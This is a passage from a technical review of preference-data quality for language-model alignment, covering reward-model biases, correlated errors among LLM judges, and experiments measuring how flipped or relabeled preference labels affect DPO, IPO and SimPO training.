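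Training on GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores appears to have raised ArmoRM's agreement with the stored labels only modestly. Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained without UltraFeedback, matched those labels just 1.6 points less often than ArmoRM. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that general-purpose labelers share much of their standard even when they were not all trained on UltraFeedback.

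Developers build a reward model by continuing to train an existing language model, and the choice of that base model affects the reward model's scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models based on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

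The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, stabilized about a third of the way through training, and never closed. Roughly 100,000 pairs from another source reduced it substantially, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones. The first Skywork-Reward models were trained on only 80,000 pairs, and the smaller is based on Llama and the larger on Gemma.

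The contrast is visible in one-word answers, but they provide little evidence of how often it changes which of two full responses a labeler prefers. Christian and colleagues did not measure how often preferences flip on ordinary response pairs. Their experiment shows that two labelers can differ systematically when their preference data are the same.

### Why agreement does not show that both labelers are right

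If labelers can inherit different standards, they can also inherit the same standard and the same blind spots. Two labelers that are both wrong about a pair always agree, because both have chosen the worse response.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had 100 human annotations, and the majority answer served as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

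n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

A human majority can be wrong, so Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench pairs with known winners. The panel was right on 92.7% of them but was still worth only 1.99 independent votes. Choosing judges from different companies helped little on the main task, where errors correlated at about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sharing a developer or base architecture had a stronger effect, and that more accurate models share more of their errors.

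*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) includes a test of ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, on 1,885 UltraFeedback pairs. The ten judges were equivalent to 3.36 independent ones, which implies an average error correlation of 0.22. UltraFeedback has no answer key, so an "error" is a disagreement with GPT-4's stored label. When several judges disagree with the same label, they may be applying a standard that GPT-4 did not.

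That correlation improves two earlier estimates, if it also holds for reward models:

- ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-V2 would agree with each other on about 70% of UltraFeedback pairs, not the 61% expected if they departed from the labels independently.
- If every pair has a correct winner, a flip rate of 25.4% would mean that each of two equally accurate labelers is wrong on about 20% of pairs, up from 15%. They would both be wrong on about 10% of the pairs where they agree, up from 3%.

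Stronger judges do not make more independent errors. On 400 RewardBench pairs, Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The errors of frontier judges and small open judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so at equal accuracy, agreement between a frontier judge and a small open one would be better evidence than agreement between two frontier judges.

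Checking judges for contradictions will not catch a shared error that is internally consistent, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. The possible explanations it gives include shared training, overly literal reading, and unstated conventions among the human raters, but its data could not distinguish between them.

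### How to tell mistakes from differences in values

Defenders of the error view can accept all these patterns and still deny that they reflect values. Some disagreements are over near-ties, and position bias is a defect. Many others are plain mistakes, which show up when a task has a checkable answer. Frick and colleagues found that ArmoRM and the first 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward each picked the wrong response on 39% of pairs with one verifiably correct answer, and no reasonable standard of quality would prefer wrong answers to math problems that often.

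Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether labelers disagree because they apply different standards or because some make more mistakes. In Luo and colleagues' test on disputed pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the Gemma-based Skywork-Reward 91.6% of the time and with the smaller Llama-based version 44.1% of the time, although both were trained on the same preference data. The larger model may make fewer mistakes, and it may also have inherited preferences closer to Claude's. Many of the prompts came from benchmarks with known answers, such as the math set GSM8K, but the researchers had rewritten them and relied on Claude's verdicts.

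Comparing the same labelers on both kinds of task is more informative. If their disagreements with the labels are mostly mistakes, labelers that do well on checkable answers should also do fairly well elsewhere. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges averaged 92% on RewardBench but only 71% on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. Their disagreements with the PKU-SafeRLHF labels were still highly correlated, at 0.60. Either faulty labels or a standard the judges share that differs from the dataset's could explain this, and someone would have to read the disputed pairs to find out which.

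Checkable tasks also cover only part of a labeler's work. A developer can use an answer key to find a labeler that prefers wrong answers, but not to settle whether a brief correct explanation is better than a thorough one. For those pairs, the developer has to decide which response the finished model should give, then check that the labeler's choices match that decision.

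## Training results when known fractions of labels are flipped

The averaging and amplification arguments lead to different predictions about how a model changes as more of its labels become wrong. Researchers have tested this by flipping a chosen share of the labels in a preference dataset, training a model on the result, and comparing it with one trained on the original labels. Standard DPO performs worse with flipped labels in nearly all of these experiments. How much worse depends on the flip rate, what the researchers measure, and most of all whether the flips follow a pattern.

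### An early experiment with a known truth

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, designed their test so that every pair had a correct winner. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on each of two datasets, the TL;DR summaries and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and treated its scores as the truth. A much smaller model, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. They then labeled the pairs with a controlled share of mistakes, which they produced in three ways:

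- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise draws the winner at random, giving the better response a probability of σ(g/γ), where g is the gap between the two true scores. A larger γ produces more mistakes.
- Gaussian noise adds a separate, normally distributed error to each response's true score and picks the response with the higher total.

The large reward model compared responses from the model before and after DPO training, so a win rate above 50% means that training helped. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, 10 more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of the labels wrong and made the model worse only when the labels were random. The paper's most quoted figure, a 30-point loss from 10 more points of noise, comes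 from the range above 40% and doesn't apply when a quarter of the labels are flipped.

The shape of the curve fits the averaging argument. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, where e is the fraction of labels flipped, flipping 10% of labels raises the amount of data needed by a little over half. Going from 30% to 40% quadruples it, from about 6 times the amount needed with no flips to 25 times.

At γ = 1, the stochastic noise that Gao and colleagues used is exactly the Bradley-Terry model applied to the large reward model's scores. A labeler that picked winners at random with those probabilities would contradict the reward model's ranking on about 21% of the summary pairs and 29% of the dialogue pairs (interpolated from Gao and colleagues' settings). When both responses come from the same small model, a flip rate of around a quarter can therefore arise even if the labeler and the reward model have the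 same preferences.

At equal noise rates, Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise, and concluded that the rate matters but not the type. That conclusion covers only noise that doesn't systematically favor one kind of response. Stochastic and Gaussian noise flip labels more often on close pairs than on pairs with a clear winner, but neither systematically favors long responses over short ones, or complying over refusing. Gaussian noise gives each response an independent error, whereas a labeler that likes headings makes the same error on every response that has them.

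With five to ten training runs per setting, the researchers did not find that stochastic and Gaussian noise did less harm than random flips at the same rate, even though these two kinds of noise flip near-ties more often than clear-cut pairs. This also counts against the argument that wrong labels on near-ties do little harm. One possible reason for the finding is that a win rate counts a slightly better response the same as a much better one.

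### Random flips in later experiments

Later researchers mostly treated a dataset's stored labels as correct and flipped some of them. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three training runs at each flip rate. They used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model to compare the results with those of DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means no loss. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, repeating a setup from the Dr. DPO tests. The ROPO tests used two 7-billion-parameter models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

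The table gives results for standard DPO with random flips. "Accuracy" is the share of held-out pairs where the trained model's implicit margin favors the response the dataset marks as chosen.

| Experiment | Model and data | Measure | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | Win rate against DPO on unflipped labels | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
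| Luo and colleagues, 2026 | Same | Accuracy | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | – |
| Cho and colleagues, 2026 | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | Accuracy | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Dr. DPO tests, 2024 | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | Accuracy | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Dr. DPO tests, 2024 | Same | Win rate against the dataset's chosen responses | 54.4 | – | – | – | 49.0 |
| ROPO tests, 2024 | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Win rate against an older OpenAI model | 90.6 | – | 86.2 | – | 82.7 |
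| ROPO tests, 2024 | Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | Same | 60.5 | – | 56.2 | – | 54.0 |
| ROPO tests, 2024 | Mistral-7B, TL;DR | Win rate against the dataset's chosen summaries | 63.0 | – | 56.8 | – | 49.6 |
| ROPO tests, 2024 | Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | Same | 56.8 | – | 42.4 | – | 35.2 |

All of these papers propose a robust alternative to DPO and use DPO as the baseline, so the researchers had little reason to tune it for noisy labels. The starting figure of 90.6% for Mistral-7B is also taken from the published score of the Zephyr chat model, so part of the drop to 86.2% may come from a difference in training rather than from the flipped labels.

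The results of the two Pythia experiments are within half a point of each other when 0%, 10% or 30% of labels are flipped, but differ by 1.6 points at 20% and 1.8 points at 40%. A difference of one or two points between flip rates is therefore weak evidence that the flip rate affected the result.

Luo and colleagues' win rates agree with the less steep part of Gao and colleagues' curve. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the win rate by 4.1 points, flipping 20% lowered it by another 4.2, and flipping 30% lowered it by another 7.2. SimPO appears to be at least as sensitive to flipped labels. When Cho and colleagues reversed a random 20% of UltraFeedback's labels, Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after SimPO training fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. The model scored 17.1% before preference training, so the flips removed nearly half of SimPO's gain.

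### Why the same flip rate costs different amounts

Much of the variation in results comes from the choice of measure. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the win rate by 15.5 points and accuracy by 1.4 points. After one pass through the data, accuracy rose slightly as the flip rate increased, from 64.7% to 65.9%, while the win rate fell from 37.8% to 26.4%.

The shrinkage formula suggests why random flips harm the quality of a model's writing more than its accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which response the model favors, and random flips don't change that. Writing quality depends on how much training has changed the model. With 30% of labels reversed, the average update toward the better response at the start of training is 40% of what it would be with clean labels, so the model will have changed less by the time training stops.

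The win rates fit this explanation. One pass on unflipped labels gave a win rate of 37.8% against the model trained for two passes. Two passes with 25% of labels flipped would give about 38%, judging by the results at 20% and 30%. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random would therefore lower this model's win rate about as much as skipping the second pass.

Win rates are hard to compare because they depend on the opponent. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 90.6% to 82.7% with 40% of labels flipped, and the Qwen model's fell from 50% to 34.5% with 30% flipped. In odds, Mistral-7B dropped from 9.6 wins per loss to 4.8 and the Qwen model from 1 to 0.53, so both lost about half of their odds of winning. The Mistral result is still milder because its flip rate was higher, but the difference is much smaller than it appears from the raw percentages.

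The number of passes through the data also matters, though results differ on whether more passes help or hurt. In the ROPO tests on TL;DR, a second pass over the original labels raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. With 20% of labels flipped, its win rate fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three, and Mistral-7B's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. These declines match the amplification view's prediction for late training.

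By contrast, the second pass helped Luo and colleagues' Qwen model at every flip rate, raising its win rate from 26.4% to 34.5% when 30% of labels were flipped. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and may have left the model less able to memorize individual pairs. Their model was also still improving quickly on clean labels when training stopped, so memorization may not have begun.

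Model size alone doesn't explain how much flipped labels hurt a model. The two models in the ROPO tests are almost the same size, but flipping 20% of the labels on TL;DR lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 14.4 points and Mistral-7B's by 6.2. Nobody has isolated the effect of size by training several sizes of one model family on the same flipped data.

The result also depends on how much the two responses differ in quality or style. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which labels were flipped according to a pattern.

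### Flips that follow a pattern

Cho and colleagues also flipped labels based on response length, so that the flipped data favored shorter responses. They used the same model, dataset and flip rates as in their random version. At a 10% flip rate, random flips lowered DPO's accuracy by 1.0 point, while length-dependent flips lowered it by 11.6 points, to 51.7%. That is barely better than guessing, and worse than the result with 40% of labels flipped at random.

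Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, used a more general pattern of flips. They built a small statistical model that estimates a flip probability for each pair from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the text is, and the size of the implicit margin. They tuned the model so that the intended share of pairs had a probability above 0.8, then reversed the labels of those pairs, so essentially every label was wrong for the kinds of pairs above the threshold.

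| Experiment | Model and data | Measure | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, 2026 | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | Accuracy | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Same | Win rate against the starting model | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
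| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | Accuracy | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Same | Win rate against the starting model | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | – | – | 73.9 | – | 65.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Same | Win rate against the starting model | – | – | 62.9 | – | 56.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | – | – | 71.4 | – | 62.1 |
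| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Same | Win rate against the starting model | – | – | 45.8 | – | 35.4 |

A simple calculation shows what the Pythia-1B model probably learned. Suppose a model has accuracy a with clean labels, and flips at rate e teach it to reverse its preference on exactly the affected share of pairs. If the test pairs contain the same share of that kind, its accuracy becomes

a − e(2a − 1)

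On HH_Golden, this predicts 79% accuracy at a flip rate of 20% and 60% at 40%, and Xu and colleagues measured 84% and 59%. On UltraFeedback, it predicts 61% and 54% at the same flip rates, and they measured 59% and 52%. The model behaved roughly as if it had learned the flips as a rule and applied that rule to new pairs. Random flips at the same rates should have left most of the accuracy on HH_Golden intact, because most labels would still have been right for every kind of pair.

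The chosen and rejected responses in the HH_Golden dataset differ so conspicuously that a model trained on clean labels can tell them apart 98.9% of the time. Of all these experiments, flipping labels did the most damage on this dataset. With 10% of labels flipped, the trained model's win rate against its own starting point fell from 87% to 34%, so training had made the model worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting when the two responses come from distinct distributions. The extra weight that DPO gives flipped pairs at large margins offers a compatible explanation, but this is an inference because the researchers did not measure the gradients.

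The win rate followed a less regular pattern on UltraFeedback, falling to 56.4% with 20% of labels flipped and then rising to 64.7% at 30%, although accuracy kept falling. With 1,000 test prompts, random variation in which prompts were sampled is unlikely to explain an 8-point rise. The rise might instead come from flipping different kinds of pairs at each rate, which would happen if the researchers restarted the small statistical model each time.

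For UltraFeedback, Xu and colleagues trained the zero-flip model on all 61,100 training pairs, but trained the models with flipped labels on only 42,400, because they removed pairs with close scores before flipping. Some of the first drop, from 68.2% to 61.8%, could therefore come from the change of dataset. This doesn't affect the later drops, which compare models trained on the same filtered pairs.

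Cho and colleagues' results also need some caution. Accuracy was lower at 10% flips than at 20% or 30%, which is not what added noise should do and may reflect variation between runs. Still, all four accuracies with length-dependent flips were lower than all four with random flips. Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to labels that contradict the model, beat DPO at every rate of random flips. With 40% length-dependent flips, however, its accuracy was 44.9%, below both DPO and chance. A loss that follows the majority label is expected to fail in this way.

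A pattern does not always mislead the model. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences as a direction in a space of features, so that they could measure how far the learned direction turned away from the true one. They tied the flips to a feature unrelated to quality. When the features followed a symmetric bell curve, DPO was no worse off than with random flips. When the features were skewed, the flips turned the learned direction:

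| Share of labels flipped | Average angle between learned and true direction |
|---|---|
| None (fit to the correct labels) | 9° |
| 10% | 16° |
| 20% | 24° |
| 30% | 37° |
| 40% | 58° |

A right angle would mean the model had learned nothing about the true preference. With 40% of the labels flipped, none of the methods tested, robust or not, recovered the true preference direction.

### Labels from small models and hurried people

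Flipping labels by an artificial rule only crudely imitates a labeler's mistakes. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) instead studies the mistakes weak labelers make on their own. In most of its experiments, a small language model supervised a larger one on math problems, database queries or safe instruction-following. The small model first wrote example answers, and the larger model learned to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. A second version of the small model then compared pairs of the larger model's responses, and the researchers used its choices for several rounds of DPO.

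After supervised fine-tuning, the larger model was more accurate than the small model that supervised it. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered performance. This held in all four combinations of task and model, including one in which a 7-billion-parameter model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one.

DPO's failure on the math problems came mainly from the small model's comparisons, though the starting model was also faulty because the example answers were unreliable. When Ye and colleagues kept the same starting model but replaced those comparisons with perfect ones, based on the known answers, DPO improved the model.

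DPO's results depended on the strength of its penalty, β. With perfect comparisons, DPO did especially well when the penalty was weak. With the small model's comparisons, it improved accuracy only within a narrow range of values of β. A weak penalty lowered accuracy by letting the model exploit the labeler's mistakes, while a strong one kept the model from correcting the errors it had learned from the example answers.

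Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a stronger penalty generally failed to protect the model from noise and sometimes hurt it. Differences in the label errors could explain why the results differ. Random errors push the model in no particular direction, so a stronger penalty only slows its learning. Ye and colleagues describe their labelers' errors as systematic, caused by faulty reasoning or social bias, and such errors do push the model in a particular direction.

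They also recruited people to write and compare answers under time limits, and used the 70-billion-parameter model as the student. DPO again did worse than their alternative, which used the comparisons to replace bad example answers and then repeated the supervised fine-tuning.

These experiments can't be plotted on the earlier curves because the researchers did not set the flip rate. The small models were also much weaker, relative to the models they supervised, than GPT-4 or ArmoRM is relative to most open chat models. But real labelers also err in consistent ways, and in this experiment consistent errors were enough to cancel the benefit of DPO.

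### Where a disagreement of 25% falls

The simplest way to use these results is to read each curve at the point where 25% of labels are flipped. If the flips are random, win rate falls by about 12 points in Luo and colleagues' results, and accuracy falls by about 3 or 4 points in the two Pythia-2.8B experiments. The ROPO tests imply that win rate falls by about 5 points for both models on UltraFeedback, and by 8 points for one model and 16 for the other on TL;DR. If the flips follow a pattern, accuracy falls by about 9 points with length-dependent flips, by 11 on Xu and colleagues' version of UltraFeedback, and by about 20 on HH_Golden.

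Disagreements between real labelers probably fall somewhere between random and patterned flips. They depend to some extent on length, style and safety, so they aren't random, but they are less predictable than flips that a formula assigns to every pair of a certain kind. The patterned experiments therefore look like a worst case.

Reading the curves at 25% also treats every disagreement as an error. The error rate estimated earlier for each labeler is 15% if the labelers' errors are independent and 20% if they share some errors. At those rates, Luo and colleagues' curve gives losses of about 6 and 8 points, compared with 12 at 25%.

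Even this reading assumes that the labels were correct before any were flipped. That was true by construction in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 and include any mistakes it made. If 15% of the labels are already wrong, flipping a random 10% of all labels leaves 22% wrong, and flipping 30% leaves 36% wrong. The model trained at "0%" is therefore already affected by GPT-4's mistakes, and the curves show the effect of adding more. Extrapolating the curve back to zero errors gives an estimate of the effect of the existing mistakes. Under the 15% assumption, the first 10% of flips in Luo and colleagues' experiment raised the error rate by 7 points and lowered the win rate by 4.1 points. At the same slope, correcting the original 15% would raise the win rate by about 9 points. The true gain from removing random errors is probably smaller, because Gao and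 colleagues' curve is flatter at low noise rates.

Wrong labels in the test set also make the fall in accuracy look smaller than it is. If 15% of test labels are wrong at random, a true fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 7. This effect applies to the accuracy figures for UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, where the researchers flipped only the training labels and tested against the stored labels.

Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels is also a poor simulation of relabeling the dataset with a new labeler. If 15% of labels are wrong, flipping 25% at random raises the error rate to 32.5%. An equally accurate reward model may reverse just as many labels, but it corrects about as many as it makes wrong, so the error rate stays at 15%. Its mistakes may follow a different pattern, however, and none of these curves measures the effect of that change.

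## Training results when the labeler is changed

Several teams have measured the net effect of changing the labeler by training the same model on different labelers' choices. Some changed only the labels on a fixed set of response pairs, while others also had each labeler select the pairs.

### Different labels on the same pairs

Training on labels from different strong judges can give very similar results. The Tülu 3 paper compared several judges in late 2024, and labels from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 Turbo produced similar models. Reversing about a fifth of the labels also had only a small effect in Geng and colleagues' relabeling experiment.

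*RLTHF* reports a larger effect from a similar share of reversals. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO on the pairs in HH-RLHF and TL;DR, using several sets of labels. For one set, they trained a reward model on the original human labels and then reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's on about 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

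| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 56.4% |
| Reward model refined with selected human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

With 4,000 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 0.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF but could explain the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR. In the flipping experiments, reversing a random quarter of the labels made models worse. Here, changing the labeler reversed a quarter of the labels and made one model better, so the flip rate alone does not predict whether a model will improve or get worse.

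The reward model had no information beyond the labels it was correcting. It learned the patterns most of them shared and applied those patterns to the exceptions. DPO can average over exceptions in the same way, but these models were trained for four passes over the data and may have memorized some wrong labels. That would explain why cleaning the labels first helped, although the researchers did not test it. Cleaning may instead have helped because the reversals brought the labels closer to Claude's preferences, without making them more correct.

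GPT-4o's baseline accuracy against the corrected labels was 74.7% on HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR. Although these disagreement rates were similar, training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the corrected ones lowered the win rate by 6.5 points on HH-RLHF but by only 1.0 point on TL;DR. Part of the difference may come from the stronger DPO penalty on TL;DR (a β of 0.5, against 0.1 on HH-RLHF).

The last row of the table comes from a reward model that started from GPT-4o's labels. The researchers then added human labels for 6% to 7% of the pairs, focusing on those GPT-4o had probably mislabeled, and used the refined reward model to relabel the whole dataset. Training on the relabeled dataset beat training on the full set of corrected human labels. They attribute this to the reward model's training data, which was filtered to leave out many doubtful pairs.

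A judge's labels did much more damage in a test from *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026). They labeled the same pool of pairs with the judge's own verdicts, with a probe, and with the benchmark's human labels, which they call gold. The probe is a small classifier that uses the judge's internal activations to predict which response people prefer. Training the probe uses a limited number of human labels and doesn't change the judge.

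One pool came from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the more polished answer is the worse one. The judge's verdicts there were right only 53% of the time. After DPO on each set of labels, the researchers measured how often the trained model favored the correct response in held-out pairs:

| Pool and size of trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
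| LLMBar, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, 3 billion parameters | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5 billion parameters | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 3 billion parameters | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

The LLMBar test set had only 80 pairs, so each of those figures has a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 11 points either way. The difference between verdict and probe labels is clear for the smaller model and borderline for the larger one. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, training on the judge's verdicts was enough to get most of the benefit.

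Some of the models trained on gold labels may have learned little more than a rule about length. A classifier that sees only response length picks the right answer 80% of the time on LLMBar and 96% on RewardBench 2, and these models did about as well. The experiment also measures accuracy, not writing quality, and the two changed differently in the flipping experiments.

### When each labeler chooses its own pairs

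Most comparisons of reward models use on-policy pairs, and each labeler selects its own. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM in their SimPO work, for example, both the pairs and the labels changed.

Frick and colleagues ran the largest such comparison, and people graded the results. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored all 128,000 with each of nine reward models. For each reward model, the chosen response to a prompt was the one it scored highest. The rejected response was the one it placed at a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. The researchers then used DPO to train one model on each reward model's pairs.

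Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024 on the trained models and the starting model before preference training. The table also lists each reward model's accuracy on Frick and colleagues' response pairs with one verifiably correct answer.

| Labeler | Arena score of trained model | Labeler's accuracy on checkable pairs |
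|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM | 1189 | 61% |
| None (starting model) | 1178 | – |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 1173 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% |

Training with the best labeler raised the model's Arena score by 38 points, which means winning about 55% of votes against the starting model. For comparison, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 50 points above the starting model. Four of the nine labelers produced no improvement, including the largest in the test, which has 340 billion parameters.

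The model trained with ArmoRM's labels scored 13 points higher than the one trained with labels from the smaller Skywork-Reward model, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 52%. The difference is about two standard errors, which is borderline for ruling out chance. The published intervals, about 9 points either way, cover only the uncertainty from sampling votes. Only one model was trained per labeler, so it is unknown how much the scores would change if the training were repeated. The test used first-generation Skywork models, so the result does not extend to Skywork-Reward-V2.

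The spread between these reward models is hard to reconcile with the similar results from Tülu 3's judges. One plausible reason is that all 16 responses come from one model. They are probably closer in quality than responses from a mixed pool, so the labeler's particular biases can affect the choice more. The reward models may also differ more from one another than strong general-purpose judges do.

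Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, compared GPT-4o with a 32-billion-parameter judge they had trained, using each as a labeler for DPO training. For each prompt, the judge ran a knockout tournament among 16 responses from an internal model at TeleAI, China Telecom's AI institute, and the researchers built DPO pairs from the two best and two worst. GPT-4o graded the trained models on AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark scored out of 10. The starting model scored 7.20, the model trained on GPT-4o's choices scored 7.40, and the model trained on the new judge's choices scored 7.60.

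GPT-4o, the grader, did not favor the model trained on its own choices, although that bias might have been expected. The evidence is otherwise weak. Yu and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, and the overall scores in their table are lower than both component scores they are supposed to summarize. Their judge was also trained partly on judging instructions in Chinese, which may have suited this benchmark.

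For anyone planning to relabel UltraFeedback, the most important result is from Melikidze and colleagues, who tried Skywork-Reward-V2 (built on Llama-3.1-8B) as a labeler because it ranked first on RewardBench 2. It scored 83.9 on that benchmark, while their own judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, scored 74.4. But in early experiments, training on Skywork's labels produced significantly worse models, so the team kept the Qwen3 judge.

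They give no figures for the loss and do not say how they chose the pairs in those experiments. If they kept the responses with the highest and lowest reward, the selection of labeler error described earlier could explain the loss. If the pairs were fixed, the labels themselves must be the cause. The two labelers do not obviously differ in how closely they match GPT-4. The Qwen judge gave the preferred response the higher score in 76.7% of 60,829 UltraFeedback samples, close to the match rates reported earlier for Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

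### How much the choice of pairs matters

Melikidze and colleagues also show how much results can change when the labeler stays the same. They gathered responses to UltraFeedback's prompts from 30 models, scored them with the Qwen judge, and built datasets using nine different rules for choosing a pair. They then trained the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on each dataset and measured the average gain across four benchmarks: GSM8K for math, IFEval for instruction-following, TruthfulQA, and AlpacaEval 2.

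Five of the rules use a small reward model that learns as labels come in and estimates the quality of each response and its own uncertainty. With these rules, the judge needs to score only two responses per prompt. In the table, "score gap" is the average difference between the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, on its five-point scale.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Score gap | Gain with DPO | Gain with IPO | Gain with SimPO |
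|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 0.96 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| UltraFeedback's rule (best of four, random other) | 0.94 | 3.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no labeler | 1.63 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.51 | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 |
| Two probable winners (DTS) | 0.27 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
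| Cautious choice of winner (MaxMinLCB) | 0.18 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Probable best and probable worst (DRTS) | 2.78 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2.59 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 |

Under DPO, the gains range from 1.6 to 13.7 points across all the datasets, and from 1.6 to 12.7 across the eight with the same judge. The choice of pairs alone therefore accounts for a difference of about 11 points. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, which used the same starting model but other benchmarks, new labels changed the result by only half a point. A developer who changes the labeler and lets it choose new pairs could easily mistake the effect of the pairs for the effect of the labels.

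The three datasets with the smallest score gaps gave the smallest DPO gains, which supports the argument that a model learns little from near-ties, whichever way the labeler decides them. The pattern does not hold for every loss function. Pairs of two probable winners had an average gap of only 0.27, but training on them raised the average by 12.8 points with IPO and 10.3 with SimPO.

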